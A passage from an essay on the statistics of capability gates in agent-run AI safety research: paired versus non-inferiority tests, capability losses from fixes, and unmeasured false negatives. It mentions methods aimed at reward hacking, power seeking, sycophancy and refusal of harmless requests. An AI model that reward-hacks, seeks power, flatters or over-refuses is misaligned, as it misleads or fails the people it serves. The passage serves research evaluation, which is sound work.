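Every model answered the same questions, which reduces the noise in the difference. The gate's pass mark was not adjusted for this, so with a correlation of 0.5, a method with a 10-point loss would pass 86% of the time. Testing the paired difference would have caught most such losses without extra questions.

A *non-inferiority test* goes further and puts the burden of proof on the method. The team first chooses a margin, the largest loss of ability it would accept in return for the safety benefit. It then assumes that the method's true loss is at least that large, and passes the method only if the data rule this out. With a one-sided alpha of 0.05, the condition is

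measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Alpha is now the chance of passing a method whose true loss equals the margin. The next table compares the options for the same 200 questions, with a correlation of 0.5:

| Rule | No loss: passes | 5-point loss: passes | 10-point loss: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if the two 95% intervals don't overlap | Over 99.9% | 99% | 86% |
| Reject if the paired difference is significantly worse | 95% | 58% | 11% |
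| Non-inferiority, 10-point margin | 89% | 42% | 5% |
| Non-inferiority, 5-point margin | 42% | 5% | 0.1% |

The last row shows why a team can't just use a small margin. With 200 questions, a 5-point margin would reject more than half of the harmless methods, many of which would be useful. Passing 90% of harmless methods at that margin takes about 820 questions. Chen and colleagues drew their 300 questions from the full MMLU test set, which has more than 14,000, so for general knowledge the obstacle is running time. They wanted the whole gate to run in minutes because they applied it to every method.

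A sensible compromise is to run the paired test on every candidate and the non-inferiority test only on the few winners. The non-inferiority margin should depend on how the model will be used. A 5-point loss in instruction following might be acceptable in a research model but not in a product.

The lenient gate passed the winner for reward hacking, which had the best safety score in the study, 96% of the gap, but lost 10.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths with 200 problems. If accuracy were 60% and the correlation 0.5, the 95% interval for that loss would run from about 3 to 17 points, and the paired test would have rejected the method. The best method for social bias lost 5.0 points on the same test, and scores for following instructions fell for all ten winners. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its announcement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", though the wording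 in the technical report is more careful.

A long search makes a lenient gate riskier, because the highest-scoring methods may be those that lose as much ability as the gate allows. In another experiment, on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues added a gate against refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed had a refusal rating of 1.047 against a limit of 1.024, and it passed only because its interval just touched the limit. The method with the highest safety score, more than twice that of the best passing method, failed this gate.

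### Useful methods that neither study could detect

Both teams retested almost only their top-ranked methods. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on new tasks and one on Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues chose from the top three methods for each failure, and audited a few lower-ranked ones to see whether scores predicted behaviour. Neither team retested a random sample of the methods it dropped, so the false-negative rates of both screens are unknown.

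Some of the misses were probably systematic. Reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models in April, and it was rare in the August study because each method had only half an hour on one GPU.

Agents also abandoned whole directions early. In April, agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few approaches and made less progress than agents that each began with a different one. In August, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 methods. When nobody tries a method, the team loses the same benefit as it would from a false negative, though the two aren't strictly the same.

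An August experiment suggests what might be lost through this convergence. It repeated two searches but allowed only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method matched the ordinary winner's benchmark score of 41% and was far safer in the Petri audit. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher on the benchmark but did worse in the audit. These were single searches, so they don't show that novelty helps, but they do show that two methods tied in a ranking by screening score can differ greatly in the behaviour the team cares about.

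The human ideas could have served as a rough check on the screen's power, since experienced researchers expected them to work. For three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability gate with a score above zero. The ideas may have been poor or may have needed tuning that the researchers had no chance to do, or one flat benchmark may have cancelled a real improvement on the others. Adding a few methods with well-established benefits would have helped distinguish these explanations.

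A direct check would have taken little compute. Retraining 30 randomly chosen rejects with three seeds each would take 45 GPU-hours at the study's usual half hour per run. That is about 6% of the training time for all 1,601 methods. If none of the 30 were useful, the share of useful methods among the rejects would be below about 10%.
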